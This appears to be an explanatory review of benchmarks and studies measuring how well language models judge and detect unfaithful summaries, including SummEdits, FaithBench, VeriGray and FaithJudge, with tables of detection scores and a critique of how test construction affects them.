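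The flaw score uses the model's probabilities directly, so it can reflect a small difference between two drafts. The critique is a single text sampled with some randomness, so a second attempt might have named a worse flaw. Writing eight critiques reduces this disadvantage, but the judge still seemed to be ahead, which suggests that chance in sampling was not the whole cause.

The models may still have known about flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques. They had learned only by imitating labellers, and better training might have produced critiques that they never wrote. Saunders and colleagues also expected that writing a critique first could help a model judge. Many current models reason at length before answering, so their judging already includes some criticising, and a CD gap measured today would not mean quite the same thing.

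### How much of this concerns faithfulness

Most of the models' critiques in the same study were about missing content, so the positive GD gap could come largely from detecting omissions. A judge that only preferred the more complete of two drafts might have a positive gap even if it never detected an inconsistency. It might also rank a full summary with an invented detail above a thinner, faithful one. Saunders and colleagues did not report separate gaps for coverage, accuracy and coherence.

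Later work still combines these qualities. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes a method in which a model picks the best of three summaries, with faithfulness and coverage each counting for 35% of the score. A gain from this selection would not show whether faithfulness or coverage had improved.

Another problem is that labellers probably missed some flaws in the gap experiment. Labellers working without help found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, while those who could see the model's critiques found fault with 78%. The judge had been trained to predict labellers' verdicts, and people from the same pool then rated the summaries it chose. If they all tended to overlook subtle inconsistencies, the judge would learn to overlook them too, and this would not lower its score.

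### Later measurements

Repeating the experiment requires someone to check the written critiques, which several later studies of criticism do not do. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) has models analyse an answer and then give a verdict, but scores only the verdict. *CriticBench* (2024) also uses accuracy in judging as a proxy for the ability to criticise. Neither method can reveal a CD gap. OpenAI's own later study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), did compare written critiques, but of computer code.

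Similar terms can also refer to different measurements. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) define a "generator-validator gap" as a lack of correlation between the scores that one model gives to the same candidate answers when writing and when checking. A model that made the same mistakes in both roles would have no gap by that definition. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three phenomena, involving computation, factual knowledge and aesthetic quality. The summaries in the 2022 experiment do not fit neatly into any of these, because labellers judged them partly on accuracy and partly on taste.

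The closest measurement on summaries is by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They made 100 tasks by pairing BBC articles with specific requests, such as a timeline of one man's experiences in the 1970s. For each task, annotators ranked five summaries, four written by OpenAI models and one drafted by a model and edited by a person. Liu and colleagues converted the ranks to scores from 1 to 5. They then had each model choose one of the ranked summaries, either by comparing pairs or by scoring each one, and recorded the human score of its choice.

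| Model | Score of its own summaries | Score of its choices, comparing pairs | Score of its choices, scoring each |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 3.38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.90 | 3.36 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| Random choice | – | 3.26 | 3.26 |

GPT-4 wrote better summaries than it chose, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that it lacked a deeper understanding of the task. But it was choosing from a pool that included other systems' summaries, most of them worse than its own, so the result is not clearly a negative GD gap. In the 2022 experiment, both drafts came from the same model, so choosing at random gave the writer's average score. Here, choosing at random gave 3.26 for every model, however well it wrote. The oldest model, text-davinci-002, appears to choose far better than it writes only because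 it could choose summaries by stronger models.

Compared with random choice, which is a more informative baseline, GPT-4 gained about 0.3 points and text-davinci-002 about 0.1. Both gains are modest, and GPT-4 would have done better by always picking its own summary. These scores are for overall quality. Liu and colleagues found factual errors in 14% of GPT-4's summaries, but did not test the models as judges of factual consistency because such errors were too rare and subtle in a sample of this size.

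*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models are better at generating text than at understanding it. This need not contradict the positive GD gap, because the paper compares models with people. In most of its language tasks, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers and worse than them at picking the right answer from a list. A model can be a weaker judge than a person and still judge well enough to improve its own drafts.

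One of those tasks used one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. A judge's score therefore depends heavily on the alternatives. In best-of-2, the alternatives are two drafts the model wrote itself, which may differ glaringly, slightly or hardly at all.

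## Detection tests made by editing correct summaries

A detector's score depends heavily on how subtle the errors are, so a test of detectors needs some control over subtlety. One way to get it is to take a summary that a person has found faithful, change a few words, and have the detector judge whether the new version is still faithful. Laban and colleagues built the SummEdits test this way in their 2023 paper, which also compared models' explanations of the "he" in the Mary Berry summary.

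### How SummEdits works

For most earlier test sets, annotators read a document and a system's summary and decided whether the summary was faithful. This work is slow, and annotators miss errors. GPT-4 flagged errors in 101 summaries that one such set, AggreFact, counted as faithful. Laban and colleagues hired someone to read GPT-4's explanations, and 80 of them identified a real error. SummEdits makes the annotator's job easier by dividing it into steps.

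1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, the seed summary. The annotator discards the seed if it is unfaithful, or if it has any other flaw, such as an incomplete sentence. Overall, 58% of seeds passed.
2. A language model writes many slightly different versions of each seed. One prompt asks for edits that keep the summary consistent with the document, and another asks for edits that make it inconsistent. The researchers recommend about 30 versions per seed.
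3. The same annotator labels each version as faithful, unfaithful or borderline. Borderline versions are unclear or depend on a subjective reading. About 6% of versions were borderline, and the researchers dropped them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made all the edits. The researchers tried using several models, but most of them rewrote the whole summary when asked for a small change. These are parts of three seeds, each with a harmless and a harmful edit:

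| Document | Seed summary | Harmless edit | Harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene from Shakespeare | "his alliance with the Volscians will bring great danger to Rome" | "his collaboration with the Volscians will bring great danger to Rome" | "his alliance with the Romans will bring great danger to the Volscians" |
| A news story | "forced to delete TikTok from their work devices" | "instructed to remove TikTok from their work devices" | "not required to delete TikTok from their work devices" |
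| A research abstract | "when training data is limited" | No change here, but "boosts" becomes "improves" earlier in the sentence | "when training data is abundant" |

The harmful Shakespeare edit only swaps the two sides, so a program that looks for unfamiliar names would miss it. The harmless edits mostly substitute synonyms, though some change the meaning a little. For example, "instructed" is weaker than "forced", and the edited summary is faithful only because the article supports the weaker word too.

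In *SUMMEDITS*, the December 2023 version of the paper by Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, an edit added an average of 3.6 words and removed 3.5, with almost no difference between faithful and unfaithful versions. A detector therefore can't do well just by flagging the summaries that the model edited most heavily.

The finished benchmark has 6,348 items, 37% of them faithful, in ten domains ranging from US bills to company earnings calls. More than one annotator labeled at least a fifth of the items in each domain, 1,419 in total. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels, and 0.92 after they removed every item that any annotator had called borderline. With this mix of labels, a kappa of 0.92 means two annotators gave the same label about 96% of the time. Some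 of this agreement comes from removing the hardest cases, so the items are clearer than the summaries a detector would be used to check in practice.

The annotation took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. Each item took roughly 85 seconds, because the annotator reads a document once and then judges many versions of one summary. Annotation for FRANK, an older test set, took an estimated half an hour per item. At that pace, a domain of similar size would cost about $6,000.

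Nine of the domains started with 40 documents each, and a pass rate of 58% leaves about 23 seed summaries per domain. The hundreds of items in a domain are all variations on those few summaries, so a difference of a few points between two domains may only reflect which documents the researchers happened to choose.

### Scores in 2023

Laban and colleagues tested ten language models and three specialised detectors, which are much smaller programs built only to check summaries. They also tested these models and detectors on 150 items from FactCC, an older set whose errors come from simple rules such as swapping a date, a number or a pronoun. The table gives balanced accuracy on both sets, where guessing scores 50%.

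| Detector | Errors made by rules (FactCC) | Edits made by a model (SummEdits) |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-001 | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| Command-XL | 61.3% | 55.1% |
| DAE (specialised) | 67.2% | 55.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| SummaC (specialised) | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4% | 59.8% |
| Davinci-002 | 74.5% | 60.1% |
| Bard | 79.3% | 63.7% |
| QAFactEval (specialised) | 93.6% | 65.7% |
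| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| Davinci-003 | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.3% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.4% |
| People | – | 90.9% |

The paper's abstract describes most language models as "close to random chance" on SummEdits. This fits five of the ten models, which scored between 52% and 60%, but not the strongest ones. A detector that scores 60% might flag 60% of the unfaithful summaries and 40% of the faithful ones, which is little help. If GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of summary, it flagged about 82% of the unfaithful ones and 18% of the faithful ones.

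Only four of the language models did better than QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and checks whether the document gives the same answers. But QAFactEval's score fell by 28 points from FactCC to SummEdits, and the score of SummaC, a detector from the same paper as the SummaC test sets, fell by 38, while GPT-4's fell by only 9. The researchers suspected that the two specialised detectors were too closely tuned to the quirks of FactCC's simple errors. A nearly perfect score on one kind of planted error can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another.

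All the language models received the same prompt on SummEdits, with no worked examples. The prompt can change a model's score a lot. On FactCC, GPT-4 averaged 91% with plain instructions but 66% with prompts that told it to act as a journalist checking facts. Claude 1.3 rose from 76% to 84% when the prompt included examples. Some models could probably have scored higher on SummEdits with prompts tailored to them.

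### Showing the detector the original summary

The researchers also ran what they call an oracle test, in which they added the seed summary to the end of the document so that GPT-4 could compare the edited version with the original. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%.

| Domain | Items | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the seed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bills | 853 | 63.6% | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
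| Sales emails | 613 | 65.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Meetings | 431 | 69.2% | 80.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Research abstracts | 466 | 75.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 664 | 69.1% | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| News | 819 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Podcasts | 500 | 68.4% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Shakespeare | 814 | 68.1% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Sales calls | 520 | 79.7% | 87.6% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
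| Earnings calls | 668 | 78.9% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| All | 6,348 | 71.3% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

Laban and colleagues concluded that the hard part of the test is matching the facts in a summary to the document without knowing what has changed. When GPT-4 was also shown the seed summary, it only had to find the few words that differed and decide whether they altered the meaning. Seeing the seed raised its score by 14 points on US bills and 12 on Shakespeare, where the relevant passage may be hard to find or understand, but by only about 3 on chat dialogues and sales emails.

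GPT-4 fell 18 points short of a perfect score without the seed and 11 points short with it, so more than a third of its shortfall came from having to match the summary to the document. The rest may come from misjudging whether a small change in wording matters, or from debatable labels.

The human annotators read and approved each seed before they labelled its edited versions, so they had the same help as GPT-4 in the oracle test. The fair comparison is therefore between their 90.9% and GPT-4's 88.9% on that test, a gap of 2 points rather than the 8 points in the paper's abstract. People who saw only the document and the edited summary might have scored well below 90.9%, but the study did not test this.

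The human score is also lower than expected, given that annotators agreed on about 96% of the items. This may be because the researchers counted "borderline" as wrong when a second annotator chose it for an item that stayed in the benchmark.

### ChatGPT as a writer and as a detector

In five of the domains the existing summaries were poor or missing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the seed summaries. Annotators judged 82.2% of these faithful. In the same study, the model's balanced accuracy as a detector was 71.3%. These two figures don't show that the model wrote better than it checked.

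They are on different scales, since a detector that passed every seed would judge 82.2% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The figures also concern different summaries. Annotators discarded the unfaithful seeds before editing began, so the detection test contains edits to summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo got right, and none of the mistakes it made as a writer. The difference in domains matters little. In the five domains where GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the seeds, its average score as a detector was 72.1%, close to its overall score.

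To measure a gap, the researchers would have needed to have the model check its own seeds, including the unfaithful ones, and see whether the seeds it passed were more often faithful than the rest. Suppose it caught 71% of the unfaithful seeds and wrongly flagged 29% of the faithful ones. Of 1,000 seeds, 178 would be unfaithful, and the model would catch 126 of them. It would also reject 238 faithful seeds. About 8% of the remaining seeds would be unfaithful, less than half the original 17.8%.

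But a model may be unusually bad at noticing its own mistakes, since whatever led it to misread a passage when writing could mislead it again when checking. If it caught only 29% of its own unfaithful seeds, the same as its false-alarm rate, then 17.8% of the remaining seeds would be unfaithful, the same share as before checking. The SummEdits results don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The 17.8% is also uncertain by about 5 points either way, because it comes from only about 200 summaries.

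### More precise edits, and newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo often made several changes to a summary at once, which made the errors easier to notice. Laban and colleagues found that detectors scored higher on summaries with several kinds of edit, and suggested that a harder benchmark could use only one kind per summary.

SummExecEdit, a benchmark from late 2024, gets more control over the changes by using "executable" edits. The editing model specifies an exact stretch of the summary and its replacement, and a program then swaps them, leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. For example, replacing "stand as" with "support" could turn "Zac Goldsmith will stand as the Conservative candidate" into "Zac Goldsmith will support the Conservative candidate". The new sentence is fluent and believable, but it wrongly implies that someone else is the candidate.

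SummExecEdit also tests whether detectors can explain the error. The best models scored around 70% for detection, and the best joint score for detection and explanation was 0.49 out of 1. The models in this newer test were mostly more capable than those of 2023, so its more precise edits are probably harder to detect, although the scores are not directly comparable with those on SummEdits.

A search found no scores on either benchmark for models released in 2025 or 2026. The last table in Salesforce's *factualNLG* (2023), the online repository for SummEdits, dates from December 2023. GPT-4 is still first with 82.1%, ahead of the newly added Gemini Pro (75.5%) and Claude 2.1 (74.4%). The table also adds three small open models that scored between 50% and 58%. With these, half of its 16 language models score about 60% or below.

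The claim that language models do worse than people on this test is therefore based on models that are nearly three years old. Current models may well match the human score. But a high score would be hard to interpret because the items and their labels have been public since 2023, and a model may have seen them in training.

Researchers still use the SummEdits items, but often for other purposes. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) uses the 819 news items to test methods for correcting errors, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) does the same with 100 of them. *PrefixNLI* (2025) cuts sentences off partway to test whether a detector can catch an error as soon as it appears.

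The nearest current figure comes from a different test. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, report a balanced accuracy of 82.7% for gpt-6-sol, a recent general-purpose model. It missed 5.9% of the unfaithful texts and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the faithful ones. GPT-4 scored almost the same on SummEdits, but the newer test included answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries, and language models had made the errors on their own, so the similar scores do not rule out progress in detection since 2023.

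### Planted errors and natural ones

An edited test has the advantage that the annotator knows exactly which words have changed. But another model planted the errors, so they may differ from those a summarizer makes. A summarizer is most likely to make mistakes where the document is difficult, such as in a description of the order in which a chip tries its boot modes. An editing model can change any detail in the summary, including one that is easy to check.

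Planted errors may also be less plausible than a summarizer's own mistakes, because language models tend to write what is probable. The research abstract in the table is about data augmentation, a way of getting more out of a small set of training data. The edited summary says the method helps when data is abundant, which a reader who knows the field would doubt without opening the paper. In the TikTok story, the full edit has staff keeping the app on their work devices but removing it from their personal ones, which is an odd rule for an employer.

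A detector could therefore score above 50% on SummEdits by flagging summaries that sound strange. The similar word counts in faithful and unfaithful edits do not rule this out. A better check would be to hide the documents from detectors and see whether their scores fall to 50%.

The faithful items are unusual too, with phrases few writers would choose, such as "possible customer" for "potential client". A detector that tends to flag awkward wording would raise more false alarms on these items than on ordinary summaries, so its score on SummEdits could be too low as well as too high.

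Laban and colleagues warn that the benchmark may favour models similar to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made all the edits. In the two sales domains, it also wrote the documents and the seeds. The researchers found no sign that scores depended on whether a person or a model had written the seed, but they could not run the same check on the edits because they had no second editor to compare.

Some evidence suggests that planted errors can mislead researchers about what detectors find hard. Liu and colleagues compared answers in which GPT-4o had inserted a single factual error with answers containing factual errors that ChatGPT and Llama had made by themselves. On the planted errors, all six detectors scored 12 to 18 points higher at finding invented claims than at finding claims that contradict known facts. On the natural errors, there was no consistent difference. These errors were about the world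 rather than a source document, and the two sets may differ in other ways, but testing only on the planted errors would have led to the wrong conclusion about the natural ones.

Scores can also be much lower on models' own mistakes. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 59% on the 320 labelled responses that Cheng and colleagues used to test judges for the FACTS benchmark, whereas GPT-4, an older model, scored 82.4% on SummEdits. The two tests differ in more than whether the errors were planted. SummEdits mostly uses documents under 2,000 words and leaves out borderline cases, while the documents and responses in the FACTS benchmark can be much longer.

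## Detection tests made from models' own mistakes

To test detectors on models' own mistakes, researchers have to collect summaries from models and ask people to find the errors. FaithBench does this for ten models from 2024. VeriGray, a later test set, reuses FaithBench's documents and adds newer models, including GPT-5, which both writes summaries and is tested as a detector.

### FaithBench

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the passages used in Vectara's original hallucination leaderboard. Half of the passages have between 106 and 380 words. Some combine texts about unrelated things to trick models into merging them. One passage mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure, then an album of the same name by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary put the song on Taylor's album.

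Each passage came with summaries by ten models from eight families, mostly small and cheap ones. To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious errors, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors over the summaries and looked for disagreement. Three of the detectors were small specialised programs, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo acting as judges. A passage qualified if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After the researchers removed garbled passages and some that required knowledge of European sport, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

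Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the doubtful words in each summary and gave each marked stretch one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | The passage | The summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | A clear error | Goldfish weigh 1 pound and koi up to 2 pounds | Koi weigh 1 pound |
| Benign | Not in the passage, but true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
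| Questionable | People may disagree on whether it is an error at all | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |

At least two people read every summary, first alone and then in discussion. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha could be as low as 0 before discussion, even among specialists, but afterwards it reached 0.75 for the summaries with clear labels.

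For the main test, each summary's label was the worst that anyone had given to any part of it. Unwanted and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful, and benign ones as faithful. This is more lenient than the strict definition of faithfulness.

RAGAS, a program that splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check each one, had the best balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 61.2%, and GPT-4o, judging whole summaries, scored 56.2% with the better of two prompts. Most of the specialised detectors scored between 50% and 55%. When RAGAS had to identify which sentences were unfaithful, its balanced accuracy fell to 50.0%, the same as guessing, partly because the scoring rule treated any sentence it had not checked as passed.

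### How choosing hard cases lowers the scores

Most detectors score "near 50%" on FaithBench, according to the paper's abstract, partly because of how the researchers chose the passages. Suppose a researcher runs two detectors on a set of summaries and keeps only the summaries on which they disagree. One of the two must be wrong about each remaining summary, so their average accuracy on those summaries is 50%, whether each was right about 80% or 95% of the original set.

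With five detectors, the effect is weaker and depends on how evenly they split. This table assumes that each detector is right 80% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Summaries kept | Average accuracy of the five detectors |
|---|---|
| All of them | 80% |
| Those with any disagreement | 70% |
| Those with a three-to-two split | 56% |

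The arithmetic applies only to detectors that helped to choose the passages. The selection would not lower another detector's score if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. In practice, the three small detectors that helped to choose the passages averaged 51.9%, and five versions of two other small detectors, AlignScore and MiniCheck, did just as badly, averaging 52.1%. Detectors evidently make mistakes on the same summaries, so a passage that five of them disagree about is hard for a sixth.

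Comparing FaithBench with other test sets gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on three sets of summaries not chosen for detector disagreement. The table gives balanced accuracy. The three language models all used the same prompt.

| Detector | News (AggreFact) | News (RAGTruth) | Meetings (TofuEval) | FaithBench |
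|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 58.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM 2.1 Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |

Every detector scored at least about 12 points lower on FaithBench than on its next-worst set. The FaithBench passages were selected partly using GPT-4o and HHEM, but not o3-mini, Llama or MiniCheck. For a detector like GPT-4o, 80% to 85% is probably a better guide to how well it does on ordinary summaries, though the other three sets use summaries from older models, whose errors may be easier to spot.

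The handling of disputed cases also affects scores. Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries and used the annotators' majority label. GPT-4o scored 62.5% under these rules, compared with 56.2% in the original paper with nearly the same prompt.

### VeriGray

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, built VeriGray from FaithBench's documents. They dropped documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as the summary. They kept the existing summaries but discarded the labels, some of which they considered wrong. They then added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. VeriGray has 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences, with each sentence labeled separately.

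| Label | When it applies | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document states everything in the sentence, perhaps in other words | A jet's black box "was opened in Moscow on Friday" | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The sentence follows from the document, which does not state all of it | A 2021 championship is "not the first" awarded without bidding, because the document mentions one from 2007 | 13% |
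| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports the sentence | A golfer ties a record with his two holes-in-one, when the record was for five in a day by all players | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | A title defence becomes the challenger's eighth instead of the champion's | About 3% |
| Out-dependent | The document supports the sentence only together with outside knowledge | Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times, when the document says he collected six green jackets | 9% |
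| Ambiguous | Two readings of the sentence or the document lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may belong to the move or to the protests | Under 1% |
| No fact | There is nothing to check | "Would you like to learn more?" | The rest |

The out-dependent label serves the same purpose as "benign" in FaithBench, but its test is stricter. Annotators had to find a reliable web page that confirmed the addition, rather than judge whether a reader would welcome it.

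Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences. When an annotator selected a sentence, software highlighted the parts of the document most relevant to it. To label a sentence unfaithful, the annotator had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Finally, five language models, including GPT-5, judged every sentence not labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the annotators rechecked each sentence where any model's judgement differed from theirs.

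### GPT-5 as a writer and as a detector

About 6% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote were unfaithful, meaning they fabricated information or contradicted the source. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and 32% for Qwen3-8B. The average over all the writers was about 15%.

These rates are based on few sentences. The 13 writer models wrote about 157 sentences each on average, so GPT-5's 6% is about nine sentences and Claude's 3% about five. The difference between those two could easily be chance, but both differ from Qwen3-8B by too much for chance to explain.

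The rates would also be higher under a strict definition. A further 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, so up to 22% were not clearly supported by the document alone. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences, and if each sentence had an independent 6% chance of being unfaithful, about 27% of summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence. Ding and colleagues found little sign that one unfaithful sentence makes the next more likely to be unfaithful, which supports assuming independence, although errors may still cluster in the summaries of difficult documents.

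Ding and colleagues removed the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact sentences from the main test of detectors. The counts below are calculated from the recall and precision they report, where precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught (of 300) | Faithful sentences wrongly flagged (of about 1,510) |
|---|---|---|---|
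| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 216 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 213 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 194 | 91 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.1% | 144 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.5% | 117 | 29 |
| Lynx 70B (specialised) | 66.1% | 116 | 98 |
| MiniCheck 7B (specialised) | 60.8% | 77 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 64 | 7 |

GPT-5 caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences (its recall), and 69.8% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). It wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful sentences, roughly the same as the share of its own sentences that were unfaithful. If it caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates when checking only its own sentences, slightly under half of its flags would be correct, because a smaller share of those sentences are unfaithful than of the full set.

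DeepSeek's V3 hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly four-fifths of the unfaithful sentences. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, caught three times as many as V3. But on Vectara's leaderboard, R1 did worse at writing faithful summaries than V3.2, a later version of V3. Reasoning training may therefore improve a model's checking while making its own summaries less faithful.

On FaithBench, the best detector that Tamber and colleagues tested with only the passage and the summary scored 68.8%. GPT-5 scored 82.5% on VeriGray, whose documents come from the same collection. Results from one other detector, MiniCheck 7B, are limited evidence, but they suggest that most of GPT-5's lead comes from GPT-5 being a better detector. VeriGray could also be easier, since it tests one sentence at a time and leaves out disputed cases, but MiniCheck 7B scored about the same on both tests. It scored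 60.8% on VeriGray, and on FaithBench it scored 55.7% when it judged whole summaries and 60.1% when it judged one claim at a time. The FaithBench scores come from runs by Tamber and colleagues, who also left out disputed cases.

The study allows only a limited comparison between GPT-5 as a writer and GPT-5 as a detector, mainly because detectors judged the sentences of all 13 writers together. Only about nine of the 300 unfaithful sentences were GPT-5's own, while roughly 50 came from Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's recall therefore measures almost entirely how well it finds other models' mistakes, many of them made by weaker models.

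GPT-5's part in checking the labels may also have raised its score. Annotators had a chance to correct wrong labels that GPT-5 flagged, but not those that only DeepSeek-R1 would have flagged, so R1's correct answers on those were counted as errors. The advantage is probably small, because people made the final decisions and any of the other four models could also have prompted a second look.

The third feature is the exclusion of out-dependent sentences. GPT-5 and the other language models mostly misclassified these, usually as faithful. Recall would probably be below 71% if unsupported but true additions counted as errors. Giving GPT-5 web pages made its out-dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more of these sentences, even though the test favoured it by using pages from the collection that the annotators had made while labelling.

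Detectors did better when limited to easy cases. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5, using web pages, labeled over 60% of sentences explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A person could skip those sentences and read only the rest, but would miss a few errors.

### Showing the judge other annotated summaries

Tamber and colleagues tried to raise scores on FaithBench by giving the judge model annotated examples. Their method, FaithJudge, relies on having ten summaries of each passage. When the model judges one summary, it also sees the other nine, with the spans that annotators marked, the labels they gave and the related parts of the passage.

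| Judge | Best score without annotated summaries | Score with nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With the annotated summaries, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 faithful ones. Its recall rose with more examples, while its false-alarm rate rose only slightly. The smallest Llama model did not benefit.

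GPT-4 made a similar but smaller gain on SummEdits when it could see the original summary. In both cases, the added text shows the judge where to look. Models summarizing the same passage can often make the same mistake, as with the two "Hourglasses", and a judge that has read a note about that mistake only has to recognise it in another summary. So the 84% does not show that o3-mini could find these errors unaided.

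The method can't be used on a new document until people have annotated several summaries of it. It suits a leaderboard, where new models keep summarizing the same passages. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by how often annotators found any kind of hallucination, and compared that order with two automatic rankings. FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, while Vectara's leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order.

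### Newer detectors

The broadest recent comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 sets of claims that people have checked against documents. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a cleaned version of it and on HoVer, a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning. Before the cleaning, researchers had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

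Scores here are macro-F1, which combines recall and precision for each of the two verdicts and averages the results. They are not comparable with balanced accuracy. Four of the sets contain summaries, two of news and two of dialogue, and the table averages these separately.

| Detector | Four sets of summaries | All 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 72.4 | 76.8 |
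| MiniCheck 7B (specialised) | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| o3 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens 8B (specialised) | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.6 | 84.4 |

GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o on both averages, so detection has improved. Most detectors do worse on summaries than on the other material, which includes answers to questions and claims to check against Wikipedia. The two DeepSeek rows are the same model with and without reasoning, which makes them a cleaner comparison than V3 and R1. Reasoning adds 12 points on summaries.

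FaithLens is a small model that Si and colleagues trained to give a verdict and an explanation. It matches GPT-5.2 but costs about 10 cents for 1,200 claims, compared with $15 for GPT-5.2. Part of its skill comes from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the explanations it learned from.

The summaries in LLM-AggreFact's two news sets come from systems that predate ChatGPT, and those in its dialogue sets come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of its time. A detector that scores 85 on these summaries may be worse at finding the mistakes of a 2026 model, which makes fewer mistakes and probably different ones.

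### Models checking their own summaries

There is little direct evidence on how well models detect errors in their own summaries. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, each model chose between its own drafts and did better than chance, but the raters judged overall quality, not just faithfulness. FaithBench and VeriGray have human labels for summaries by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both models also served as detectors. The published scores combine the results for all the writers, but anyone with the data could work out how well each model did on its own summaries.

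The answer would be imprecise in any case because the samples are small. If GPT-5 caught 71% of the nine or so unfaithful sentences it wrote in VeriGray, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way. FaithBench has 40 unfaithful summaries by GPT-4o, which would narrow the margin to about 15 points.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) suits this question because its six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both write and judge summaries of Arabic news and Saudi privacy policies. Tamber and colleagues use a smaller version of this design, with three models, and report how many of each writer's responses each judge flagged. Every model responded to the same 511 prompts. Of these, 222 asked for summaries, and the rest asked for answers to questions or descriptions of businesses. The judges saw other models' annotated responses, as in FaithJudge.

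| Writer | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **64** | 29 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | **31** | 71 |
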